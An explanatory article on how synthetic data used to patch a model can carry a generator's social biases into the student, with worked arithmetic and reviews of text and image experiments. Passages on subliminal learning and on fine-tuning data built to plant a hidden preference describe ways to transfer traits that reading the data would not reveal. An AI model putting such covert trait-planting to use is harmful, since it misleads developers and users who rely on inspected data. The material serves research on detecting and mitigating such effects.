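# Whether synthetic data used to correct a model imports the generator's hidden biases

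## What a synthetic data patch is and how a generator's traits can enter it

In AI development, synthetic data is text, images or labels produced by a generative model and used alongside, or instead of, material from people. Developers often use it to correct a weakness in a model when they have too few real examples of the task. A synthetic data patch is the set of generated examples they add to training for this purpose. The model that produces the examples is the generator, or teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. The two may be copies of the same model or entirely unrelated.

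A generator also has opinions, habits of phrasing, and associations between jobs and kinds of people, and these can show in its output even when the developer asked for something else. It takes testing to learn whether the student picks them up, how strongly, and whether anyone could have noticed them beforehand, and the answers differ from case to case.

### How a student learns from a generator

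In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its prediction errors. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it further on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. Many also go on to train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. This training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, either directly or through a separate reward model trained to predict which answer was marked as better.

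Generated material can enter at either stage. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes pipelines in which larger teacher models write instructions and answers for SFT, and others in which a stronger model replaces human annotators in marking preferences. In the second kind, the student may never train on a sentence the stronger model wrote, but it still picks up that model's leanings from the preferences the model marked.

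Distillation means training a student to imitate a teacher. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a distribution q to the possible next tokens and the student assigns a distribution p. A developer with access to the teacher's internals can use all of q, and training minimises the sum over all positions of D(q ‖ p), where D measures how far apart the two distributions are. A developer who has only the teacher's text knows only which token the teacher produced at each position. The target then puts all its probability on that token, and van Duijn and colleagues point out that the objective reduces to ordinary SFT on the teacher's writing.

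Training on an SFT patch that a model wrote distills that model, whatever the developer meant the patch to do. Learning any regularity in the patch lowers the loss if it helps to predict the next token, whether that regularity is the intended lesson or a mannerism of the generator.

### Why developers patch with generated data

The plainest reason to use synthetic data is that real data is scarce. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 practitioners and 10 specialists in responsible AI from 14 organisations in the United States for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*. One practitioner could produce expert-level mathematics and science examples in bulk without recruiting mathematicians or scientists. Practitioners also hoped to add examples of groups that their real data barely covered, though many reported that the generated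 examples depicted small populations badly.

Synthetic patches can also target unsafe behaviour. One of the practitioners generated instruction-following examples to bring a model into line with safety requirements. A safety-trained generator tends to refuse to write the offensive material that such work needs, so participants often chose generators that they believed to be "unaligned", even though the patch was meant to make a model safer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a more targeted method that uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separately readable features. The autoencoder shows which safety-relevant features are missing from the existing fine-tuning examples, and a generator then writes examples for those features.

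*Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) formally defines a generator aimed at one student's shortcomings as a function that takes a labelled dataset and a student fine-tuned on it, and returns a new dataset. The same base model, fine-tuned on the new dataset, must do better on average on a chosen metric. A patch can meet this definition and still change the student in any way the metric doesn't measure.

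A patch helps only if the generator contributes information the developer lacked. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* for a model that trains on a base dataset and then serves a target population. If the generator has learned only from the base dataset, its output repeats the gaps in that dataset and may widen them. The extra examples can still smooth the model's decisions somewhat, but they add no information about the people missing from the dataset. By contrast, in a medical-imaging case that Kulynych and colleagues count as a success, the image generator had trained on external collections, including unlabelled images from the intended place of use, and its images made a diagnostic classifier more consistent across demographic groups.

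The same requirement makes it hard to avoid importing the generator's unwanted traits. A developer uses an outside generator because it has learned things that the developer's own data do not contain, but has no simple way to import only the wanted part of what it learned. Checking the result is also difficult because it requires representative real test data, and a shortage of such data is often what prompted the patch.

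### Three routes of import

A generator's bias enters most visibly through the content of its examples. An example can state a stereotype outright or imply one, as in a story where a patient takes the female surgeon for a nurse and the narrator treats the mistake as natural. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, coined the term bias inheritance for a student's acquisition of social bias from generated training data, and measured it in controlled experiments. Someone reading the examples one by one can, in principle, catch biased content. Most of the checking that Kapania and colleagues heard about was of this kind, which participants called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". It has limits even for content. One practitioner, who used a model to vary test prompts, noticed that the word "red" led it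 to "bloody" as well as to other colours, and did not know whether political or racist variants had also entered the data.

Reading the examples is much less useful for detecting a skewed or narrowed distribution, because each example is acceptable and the fault lies in the proportions. Li and colleagues asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for professional biographies with a prompt that gave no cue about gender. The model wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession they studied, including software engineer and professor, with the sole exception of architect. A developer worried about stereotypes would not have expected the skew to run in this direction.

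A generator's output can narrow for trivial reasons. A practitioner in the interviews wanted test prompts covering many social identities, but "all the responses were about tacos" because one sample in the generator's instructions happened to mention Mexican food. Ordinary settings can also cause narrowing. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had a small language model complete the openings of real biographies. At low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often, the completions used a clearly poorer vocabulary than the human originals. At a higher temperature, the difference nearly vanished. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that a model left to write its own exercises over-samples the skills it already has, and proposes basing generation on a profile of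 the model's observed failures instead. Over repeated rounds, this loss of variety can end in model collapse, in which rare cases disappear and quality then falls.

A trait can also pass through statistical signals unrelated to the data's content. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a teacher model with a preference, such as a favourite colour, writes lists of random-looking numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers becomes more likely to name that colour as its favourite. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts vary widely in meaning. Reading such data, or counting the topics or groups it mentions, would not reveal the trait.

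### The mixture formula and a worked example

Simple arithmetic covers a good deal of the distribution route. Let g be the bias ratio, the share of the training set that consists of generated, possibly biased examples. Then

training distribution = (1 − g) × real distribution + g × generated distribution

Li and colleagues define g as the fraction of the student's training examples that come from the generator. They varied it from 0, where all the data is real, to 0.5.

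In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 real biographies of surgeons, only 200 of them about women. The surgeon's family comes up in 10% of the women's biographies and 10% of the men's. To correct the imbalance, the developer has a generator write 500 biographies of women and 500 of men. The generator mentions family in 40% of the women's biographies and 10% of the men's.

| | Real | Generated | Combined |
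|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Of women | 200 (20%) | 500 (50%) | 700 (35%) |
| Women's biographies that mention family | 20 of 200 (10%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 220 of 700 (31%) |
| Men's biographies that mention family | 80 of 800 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 130 of 1,300 (10%) |

The patch raises women's share of the set from 20% to 35%, as intended, but it also creates a new association. In the real data, mentions of family were equally common for women and men, whereas in the combined data they are three times as common for women. Women account for 20 of the 100 real biographies that mention family, and for 220 of the 350 in the combined set. Each generated biography may still be plausible and inoffensive, since many surgeons have children, and a reviewer could approve all 1,000 without misjudging any of them.

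The figure is 31% because the generator supplied 500 of the 700 women's biographies. The generated share among women is therefore 0.71, and 0.29 × 10% + 0.71 × 40% gives 31%. Using g = 0.5 in the formula would give only 25%, the midpoint between 10% and 40%. This gap will appear whenever a patch concentrates on a scarce group, because the generated share is then highest for the people the patch was meant to help, and there are few real examples of them to dilute it.

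Using less generated data reduces the gain in representation more than it reduces the unwanted difference in family mentions. If the developer adds 250 biographies instead of 1,000, in the same proportions, g falls to 0.2 and women make up 26% of the set. Family still appears in 70 of the 325 women's biographies, or 22%. The gain in representation is two fifths of what it was with 1,000 biographies, but the gap between women and men in family mentions is still a little over half its earlier size. Correcting the generator's rate of family mentions would work better, but the developer would have to think of counting them.

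### Import, amplification and the bias that was there before

The formula describes the training data, but training does not reproduce those proportions exactly in the student. Amplification is the amount by which the skew in the trained model exceeds the skew in its training data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners' work, measures it by subtracting the gap between groups in the labelled data from the gap in the model's predictions. In the surgeon example, the data gap is 21 percentage points. If a student mentioned family for 45% of women and 10% of men, its gap would be 35 points, of which 14 would be amplification.

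A student can become more skewed than its training data even when the generator is unbiased. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions. Each answer followed the majority view of one of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and the share of answers from one group was set at eleven levels from 0 to 100%. Under each of five sequences of training methods, all the models ended up further from an even split than the data on questions that the data covered. When the models reasoned before answering, however, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data. A student that is more skewed than its patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch contains another, undiscovered bias.

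Students also start with biases of their own. The problem is acute in the main experiments of Li and colleagues, where a model trains on its own text, so student and generator share the same biases from the start. Ordinary training on human text can shift a bias as well. Proskurina and colleagues scored a model on how unequally it recognised men's and women's professions from their biographies, with higher scores meaning more inequality. The score was 10.32 for the base model, 13.18 after training on human biographies, and 15.84 after a first round on biographies with human openings and generated continuations. Slightly more than half of the total rise of 5.52 appeared before any generated text was used, so comparing the last model only with the base model would wrongly attribute that part to the generated text. The remaining 2.66 points also include the effect of one more round of training,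 whatever the text. The study separates this effect from that of the generated text by also training repeatedly on human biographies alone.

A matched control is a student trained in the same way on data that lack only the suspected trait, or that come from a neutral generator. It is needed because a before-and-after comparison combines the effect of the data with the effect of training itself, and the two can work in opposite directions. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model Qwen3-14B on examples built to induce a preference for New York City, after screening out anything that visibly concerned the city. The model named New York as its favourite place in 75.8% of answers before training and 3.4% afterwards. A copy fine-tuned on a dataset without the planted preference fell further, to 0.8%, so the New York data raised the rate by 2.6 points relative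 to the control, although the before-and-after comparison alone would suggest that they had nearly eliminated the preference. That is a small difference in one model, and Wang and colleagues list the drop among their unexplained anomalies. With data built to favour Ronald Reagan, the two comparisons agree. The rate rose from 9.4% to 98.4%, and the control showed no change above the threshold that Wang and colleagues had set. Researchers cannot tell whether the two comparisons will agree until they have trained the control.

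Which control data count as matched depends on the trait the developer suspects. A student trained only on the 1,000 real surgeons could be used to judge the patch as a whole, but its training data differ from the patched student's in the number of women, the amount of text and the prose style. To isolate the family association, the developer would keep the generated biographies and lower the rate of family mentions for women to 10%. The developer cannot edit out a signal unrelated to the content, because nobody knows which words carry it. The control data must then come from a generator that lacks the trait but otherwise resembles the original. Experimenters can arrange this by planting a trait in only one of two copies of a model. A developer who buys text from a commercial generator, and does not know which traits to suspect, will often have no copy that lacks the trait.

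## Biased biographies and survey answers written by a language model

Researchers can study how bias passes from a generator to a student without knowing which traits the generator carries, by prompting it to write biased text. Li and colleagues did this in bias inheritance experiments that appeared at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write biographies and answer survey questions under prompts designed to bring out bias. They then mixed the results with real data and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture, with generated examples making up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the training set.

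The gender experiments used 3,600 training examples. The real ones came from BiasinBios, a collection of biographies from the web. Each of six professions (architect, dentist, nurse, painter, professor and software engineer) had 600 biographies, half of them about women. The student learned to name the profession from the text. The cultural experiments covered Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish culture. They used 2,833 examples built on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from two large international surveys, with the average human response as the correct answer.

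### Six ways of asking for bias

Three distinctions define the bias types. A contextual prompt describes one person, while a contrastive prompt describes two and makes the model choose between them. An explicit prompt states the group, and an implicit one gives only a name. Explicit prompts state either one characteristic (single) or several (intersectional). Names already suggest both gender and culture, so Li and colleagues did not split the implicit types this way.

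| Bias type | Example of a request |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | A biography of a female professor |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | A biography of a 40-year-old male professor influenced by Portuguese culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A biography of someone called João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | A man and a woman are software engineers at one company: a biography of the outstanding one |
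| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same choice, but the woman is 20 with an Arabic cultural background and the man is 40 with a Chinese one |
| Contrastive, implicit | The same choice between María and Wei |
| Neutral (gender experiments only) | A biography of a professor |

The survey prompts followed the same scheme. In a contextual prompt, for example, the model answered as a person influenced by Spanish culture. In a contrastive prompt, it judged whether a person influenced by Spanish culture or one influenced by Arabic culture would agree more that making one's parents proud is a main goal in life.

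"Biased" is a strong word for some of these requests, because they don't call for stereotypes. For example, a biography of a female professor counted towards the bias ratio even if it contained no stereotype.

### What changed for men and women

The first test repeated the training task on 1,800 unseen biographies, half of them about women. At every bias ratio and for every bias type, accuracy rose on men's biographies and fell on women's. Li and colleagues' charts show that this narrowed the gap between the groups, since accuracy was roughly 80 to 82% for men and 84.5 to 87% for women, yet they describe it as a widening gap between a majority and a minority group. The drop for women is statistically clear but amounts to at most two or three percentage points, or about 20 to 25 of the 900 women's biographies.

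When the student recommended salaries for 60 real biographies, evenly split by gender within each profession, the gap between men and women widened as the bias ratio rose. In the charts, recommendations rose from about $115,000 to $135,000 for men and from about $100,000 to $115,000 for women. Every bias type except contrastive implicit showed this pattern. The biographies describe different people, so a gap at a bias ratio of zero could reflect differences in experience, and the growth of the gap is better evidence of bias.

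In the hiring test, the student model had to pick one of eight names, a man's and a woman's from each of the four cultures. The prompt stated that all eight candidates had similar qualifications. Students trained on generated biographies picked Spanish names more often and Arabic names less often than the student trained only on real ones, and the increase was larger for Spanish men than for Spanish women. The generated biographies were meant to correct gender bias, but they also changed how the model treated cultures.

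The test used 60 choices per profession, or 360 per condition. If all eight names were equally likely, each would have a 12.5% share with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so small differences between conditions mean little. The effect of the bias ratio is also unsettled. In the preprint by Li and colleagues, the largest gain for Spanish men over Spanish women occurs at bias ratios of 20% and 50%, but in the published version it occurs at 5% and 10%.

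### Why the neutral prompt had the largest effect on hiring

The neutral prompt produced larger hiring disparities than any of the six prompts designed to bring out bias. In most of those six, the researchers fixed who could appear in a biography by naming a gender or drawing names from lists, and the generator filled in the rest. The neutral prompt left the choice of person to the generator as well. The whole generated part of the training set therefore reflected the generator's defaults for professors or nurses, and nothing in the prompt corrected the proportions. Li and colleagues attribute the result to this lack of balance.

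Li and colleagues' explanation is plausible but incomplete. The neutral biographies described more women than men in nearly every profession, yet Spanish men gained more in the hiring test than Spanish women. Training on more biographies of women evidently did not make the student model choose women. The generator may also have produced names and backgrounds from certain cultures more often, but Li and colleagues counted only gender. A direct test would keep the neutral prompt and discard surplus biographies until men and women were equal in number. If the hiring disparities then shrank, gender balance would be the likely cause.

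The result matters because developers are most likely to use the neutral prompt. Many might ask for a few hundred biographies of professors and see no reason to worry, whereas few would create corrective data by asking which of two colleagues is outstanding.

### Gains and losses on cultural tasks

In the cultural experiments, the students classified 16,980 examples from 16 public test sets. Li and colleagues divided the tasks into those directly related to bias, such as detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults, and those only indirectly related to it, such as detecting hate speech, vulgar language and spam. They scored each student by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results over the labels.

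On the indirectly related tasks, scores generally improved for all four cultures when generated answers made up 10 or 20% of the training data, and for Spanish they improved even at 50%. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra data helped the model generalise. On the directly related tasks, scores fell even at low ratios and kept falling as the ratio rose. All these changes were small, since the charts for each culture span only two to four points.

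The direct and indirect tasks are less distinct than their names suggest. One "indirect" test set consists of tweets collected to identify misogyny, and another covers hatred of immigrants and women. The results show that the same patch can improve some classifiers and harm others, but they are weaker evidence that the outcome depends on how closely a task relates to social bias.

Many of the generated survey answers were wrong. When Llama answered as a member of a given culture, it matched the human survey answers only about 35 to 60% of the time, and it did worse for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish. A developer who used such answers to make up for missing Arabic respondents would train the student on many opinions that Arabic respondents did not express.

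Li and colleagues also had the students write stories about characters with names from each culture, and counted negative adjectives. The share of negative adjectives fell for Spanish characters at every bias ratio, but rose noticeably for Arabic characters at ratios of 20% and 50%. The change in the hiring test also favoured Spanish names and disadvantaged Arabic ones.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the model for five rounds, each time on real biographies mixed with 50% neutral generated ones. Men's recommended salaries rose and women's fell, by a few thousand dollars at most, while accuracy declined for both groups. They don't report the same test with real biographies alone, so repeated fine-tuning may explain part of the trend.

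### How far the result reaches

In the main experiments, the student was a copy of the generator. Li and colleagues leave training on other models' data to future work, along with preference training and other alternatives to supervised fine-tuning. Training a model on its own text may just strengthen associations it already has, and a student with different associations might be affected differently.

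The experiments also lack a matched control made of generated text, so a higher bias ratio adds model-written prose as well as any bias from the prompt. Li and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of real and generated text and found that the two usually formed clearly separate clusters, so the style of the generated text may have partly affected the student. Comparing two generated conditions avoids some of this problem. The neutral prompt and the contextual single explicit prompt differ by only one word, the gender, so the larger hiring disparities under the neutral prompt are hard to attribute to generated prose in general.

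Such patches can also shift the judgements of other student models, but the direction varies. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues replaced half of a set of 89,600 biographies from seven professions with generated ones. After the patch, the model recommended lower salaries for men and higher salaries for women. It had already chosen women for roughly three quarters of the jobs before the patch, and men's share fell further under every bias type. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training for fairness had made the model favour women and that the generated data reinforced this.

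When half of the training data was generated, salary recommendations rose more for men than for women in all four Qwen3 models tested, which ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Women's share of hiring choices fell, and the salary gap generally grew with model size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had further trained on the output of its R1 model, moved in the opposite direction on both tests. The prompts came from the same set throughout, so a developer could not have predicted these directions from them. The same kind of patch needs testing again for each model that will train on it.

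### Three attempts to remove the inherited bias

Li and colleagues tried three remedies during fine-tuning. All of them reduced the harm on average, but none worked throughout.

The token method starts each generated example with a sentence warning that the text may contain bias. It relies on the model to detect the bias, and it worked best on simple tasks. It helped with classifying biographies and, under several bias types, with salaries at every bias ratio. On hiring, it helped only modestly, at a ratio of 5%. When 5% of the data came from explicit comparisons of a man and a woman, the warning seemed to draw the model's attention to the contrast and strengthen the bias.

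The mask method replaces names and cultural labels with a placeholder, and words such as "he" and "she" with "they". It helped most when generated data made up only 5% of the set and when the bias lay in explicit comparisons. It helped less at higher ratios and was generally the weakest of the three methods on the gender tasks. Masking removes useful context but leaves the rest of the biography unchanged. If a generator writes more about family life in women's biographies and more about prizes in men's, that difference remains after masking.

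The loss method changes the training objective by adding a penalty for any difference between the average representations of real and generated examples:

alignment loss = (E_real[φ(x, y)] − E_generated[φ(x, y)])²

Here φ(x, y) is the vector that the model's final hidden layer produces for a question x and its answer y, and E is the average over the examples. The method did best on hiring and salaries, but at a ratio of 50%, some students still did slightly worse than those trained without generated data, particularly when the prompts had used names or several characteristics at once. A likely weakness is that the penalty compares only averages. Two datasets can have the same average and still link gender to other details in different ways.

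None of the three remedies did well on survey answers from contextual single explicit prompts. The real and generated examples had almost the same question, and only the answer differed. Masking the culture does not correct a wrong answer, and the loss method has little effect because the two sets of vectors are already close. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning remedies are not enough for subtle biases, and that developers also need to change how they generate the data.

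### When the skew comes from examples in the prompt

Changing the generation process requires knowing where the skew came from. Developers often give a generator a few dozen real records and ask for more like them. The generator picks up the pattern from the prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If the records are skewed, the generated data can be skewed even when the generator didn't already have that bias.

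Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, had four open models generate rows of tabular data, such as census or medical records, from examples in the prompt. As a group's share of the examples rose, its share of the generated rows rose in proportion. This link grew stronger as the number of examples increased from 20 to 80, so larger prompts, which make synthetic data more realistic, also make it reproduce the examples' skew more closely.

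The models copied associations as well as proportions. In one test, the prompt required equal numbers of men and women, and the researchers varied only how often the women in the examples had high incomes. The rate of high incomes among generated women followed the examples, while the rate among generated men stayed near one half. In another test, the examples made high incomes more common among Black women and white men than among white women and Black men. The models also reproduced this pattern, which a check on gender or race alone could miss.

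Recasens and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on the generated data picked up the skew. They used 80 records as examples to generate 5,000 rows, trained ordinary classifiers on those rows, and tested them on records of real people. For the COMPAS dataset, which concerns reoffending, they replaced 30 or 60% of the example records with invented records of African-American offenders who had reoffended but were otherwise unremarkable. The gaps below are the absolute differences between African-American people and everyone else in how often they received the favourable label, either in the data or from the classifier.

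| Generator | Planted examples | Gap in generated rows | Gap in classifier's predictions | Classifier's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-70B | 0% | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-70B | 30% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-70B | 60% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

A developer who checked only the F1 score would have noticed little or nothing. But the effect on the generated rows is more reliable than the effect on classifiers. With IBM's Granite-8B as generator, the gap in a random forest's predictions grew from 0.12 to 0.29 at 60% planted examples in the paper's main results. In a separate comparison in the same paper, with the same generator, dataset and kind of classifier, the gap shrank from 0.52 to 0.41, although it grew for the other three kinds of classifier.

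### Separating the prompt's skew from the generator's

Recasens and colleagues describe the generated data as a mixture, much like the training mixture in the surgeon example:

generated distribution ≈ (1 − α) × the model's default distribution + α × the distribution it infers from the examples

The weight α represents the influence of the examples. Recasens and colleagues do not estimate it, but they use an experiment to separate skew caused by the generator from skew caused by the examples. They first run the prompt without examples to see what the model writes by default. They then add examples taken from that default output. These add no outside information, so any change must come from the format or length of the prompt. Finally, they alter one attribute in a known share of the examples. Any skew present before this last step comes from the generator, and any further shift comes from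 the examples. Li and colleagues' neutral prompt resembles the first step because it shows whom the generator writes about by default.

The sources of bias in the COMPAS results are harder to separate, because the unaltered examples were real records that were already skewed. In random sets of 80 real records, the gap usually fell between about −0.35 and 0.09, where a negative value means African-American people received the favourable label less often. Mistral's gap before any planting was −0.19, which is well inside that range and might come entirely from the records. Qwen's was −0.51, which is outside the range and suggests that Qwen added its own bias. Planting 30% of the examples then widened Qwen's gap by another 0.21.

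Bias from the prompt and bias from the generator can also cancel out. In the diabetes data, Qwen initially assigned diabetes to young people much less often than to older ones, with a gap of 0.70. When young people with diabetes made up 60% of the examples in the prompt, the gap fell to 0.20. Someone who saw only the final rows would conclude that there was little bias, even though both the prompt and the generator were strongly skewed.

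How well a remedy works also depends on whether the bias comes mainly from the examples in the prompt or from the model itself. Recasens and colleagues tried removing examples from the prompt until the gap among the rest was at most 0.02. With 30% planted examples in the COMPAS data, this cut the gap in the classifier's predictions from 0.32 to 0.12 for Granite, but only from 0.43 to 0.36 for Qwen, because it could not remove Qwen's own bias. Telling Qwen to balance the labels instead cut the gap in its generated rows from 0.72 to 0.06, but the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.56 to 0.39.

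## Generated images added to unbalanced image datasets

In most of the text experiments so far, the student was a copy of its generator. With images, the two usually do different jobs. The generator creates pictures, and the student is often a classifier that identifies what a picture shows. A bias imported by a classifier appears as unequal accuracy rather than as stereotyped pictures. For example, the classifier may miss a disease more often in women than in men.

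An image dataset can be unbalanced between classes, as when a collection of pet photographs has few Bengal cats, or between groups within a class, as when most patients with a disease are men. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) explains that a classifier trained on such a dataset does better on some groups than on others. Developers can respond by generating more pictures of the scarce groups. They usually use a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written prompt, until a picture remains.

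Developers often fine-tune the generator on their own real images first, with the labels written out as prompts. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that gave the patient's age and sex and whether the chest scan was normal or had signs of COVID-19. The prompt then serves as the generated image's label, so any image that doesn't match its prompt is mislabeled in the training data.

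### How stereotypes enter the pictures

As with the written biographies, the generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. Particular phrases can also produce stereotypes. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (Chen, Hirota and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to redraw photographs from their captions, and phrases such as "tribal dancer" produced stereotyped figures. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that demographic biases in generated faces also depend on the emotion requested, even though emotion has no obvious link to demographics.

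Stable Diffusion often generates water behind a water bird even when the prompt puts the bird on land, and a classifier trained on such images may learn to recognise the water.

Generators do worse on rare cases because they have had few examples to learn from. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 68,000 chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, then requested equal numbers of images of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients. Automatic classifiers checked each image against its prompt, and the researchers dropped a prompt after repeated failures. Their counts imply that they dropped about 37% of the prompts for Asian patients and under 0.2% for every other group. The generator had learned from 45,102 real images of White patients but only 2,452 of Asian patients. Scarcity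 is probably not the whole explanation, because the generator had only 5,521 real images of Hispanic patients, yet prompts for them almost never failed.

### Twenty photographs of a cat breed

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, tested generators on a task with no social content, distinguishing the 37 cat and dog breeds in the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset. To create an imbalance, they cut three cat breeds to 20 training photographs each and five others to 50 each. The remaining breeds kept about 155 each.

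Gupta and Brown then added 500 images to each scarce breed. The images came from three sources. The first was ordinary transforms of the real photographs, such as flips, rotations, blur and colour changes. The second was FastGAN, a small generator designed for limited data, which they trained on each breed's few photographs alone. The third was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been trained on a vast number of web images before they fine-tuned it on the same photographs. They trained a classifier on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and tested it on real photographs.

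| Images added to each scarce breed | Accuracy on scarce breeds | Accuracy on common breeds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 93.8% | 12.8 |
| 500 ordinary transforms | 79.1% | 93.9% | 14.8 |
| 500 from FastGAN | 77.8% | 93.3% | 15.4 |
| 500 from Stable Diffusion | 82.7% | 93.8% | 11.1 |
| 250 from each generator | 80.7% | 93.7% | 12.9 |

FastGAN widened the gap it was supposed to close, a statistically significant change (p = 0.013). Stable Diffusion narrowed the gap by 1.7 points, but three runs are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.35).

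To find out why FastGAN did harm, Gupta and Brown compared how the classifier represented real and generated images internally. For the breeds with 20 photographs, the FastGAN images formed two or three tight clusters away from the real ones. This is called mode collapse, where the generator keeps producing a few similar pictures. The Stable Diffusion images broadly overlapped the real ones. In one run, accuracy on the Birman, one of the 20-photograph breeds, fell from 47.5% to 30% with FastGAN.

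The result fits the rule that a patch helps only if the generator contributes information the developer lacked. FastGAN's only information about Birmans came from the 20 photographs that the classifier already had, whereas Stable Diffusion had been trained on a great many images of cats. Ordinary transforms add no information either, and they also widened the gap on average, though less consistently. Part of the harm may therefore come from adding 500 derivatives to 20 photographs, whatever method the developer uses to make them. Added images made up 96% of the training data for the scarcest breeds, and Gupta and Brown did not try adding fewer.

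They suggest that FastGAN becomes harmful between 20 and 50 photographs per breed, but they tested only those two sizes and call the threshold a hypothesis. The two sizes also came from different breeds, so the results may differ because some breeds are harder to generate.

### Experiments in which bias did not always grow

Two studies from 2024 examined the effects of generated pictures spreading through training data without anyone trying to correct an imbalance. Chen and colleagues took about 2.8 million captioned web images from the CC3M dataset and replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of them with pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the same captions. They trained OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on each version. As the generated share rose, the gap in the model's picture-retrieval performance widened between age groups, narrowed between men and women, and stayed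 the same between people with lighter and darker skin. Half of their results showed no clear trend.

They also trained two captioning models on COCO, another set of captioned photographs, and measured how much the captions revealed about skin tone. The score is how much better a classifier can guess a person's skin tone from the model's captions than from human ones, after the words that state skin tone are removed. ClipCap's score rose from 1.1 with real images to 3.1 with only generated ones. The other model's score was 2.2 in both cases.

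Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of consistent growth. The first is that the real datasets were already badly skewed. CC3M's validation images, for example, showed 3,166 people with lighter skin and 318 with darker skin. By the mixture formula, replacing one distribution with a similarly skewed one changes little. The second is that Stable Diffusion 1.5 often blurred faces when it drew several people, and a student model cannot learn stereotypes about age or gender from faces too blurred to show either. A better generator would remove this accidental protection, which Chen and colleagues warn against relying on. Their experiment kept the human captions throughout, so it could not measure any skew that a developer's own prompts would add.

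In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a new generator on the current dataset, added its images to the dataset, and trained several classifiers on the result. They did this for ten rounds on two datasets of small images and for four rounds on Hard ImageNet, where the background often indicates what the object is.

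On handwritten digits in three colours, most classifiers improved, and starting with an uneven mix of colours did not increase bias much. On small photographs grouped into 20 broad classes, classifiers trained from scratch treated the hidden subclasses more equally by two measures, but accuracy also fell, by up to 20% for the smallest classifier. The gap between subclasses can narrow because a classifier gets worse at recognising all of them. Classifiers that started from pretrained weights more often declined in both accuracy and fairness. On Hard ImageNet, the classifiers relied less on backgrounds, though accuracy again tended to fall.

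Zhang and colleagues propose a formula for these mixed results, in which each round multiplies the existing bias:

bias in next round = (1 − γ) × (1 + δ_D + δ_Q(1 − q) + δ_U u) × bias in this round

Here γ is the classifier's capacity to reduce bias, q is the quality of the generated images, and u is the degree to which they over-represent typical cases. The constants δ_D, δ_Q and δ_U represent the effects of the dataset's own bias, poor image quality and over-representation. Bias grows when the whole factor exceeds 1. The formula is a conjecture, with no values estimated from the experiments. It also can't represent bias imported from the generator, because a classifier that started with zero bias would stay at zero however biased the generator was.

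### Generated faces

CASIA-WebFace, a training set for face recognition, is 84.5% Caucasian and 1.6% Indian, according to *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025). The paper describes an earlier attempt to reduce the resulting bias with generated faces.

The review *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) compares models on a benchmark of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. All of them performed best on Caucasian faces, whether they had trained on real or generated images. Models trained on real images did worst on Asian faces, while those trained on generated images typically did worst on African faces. The generators may have added a skew of their own, but the training sets differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show whether they did.

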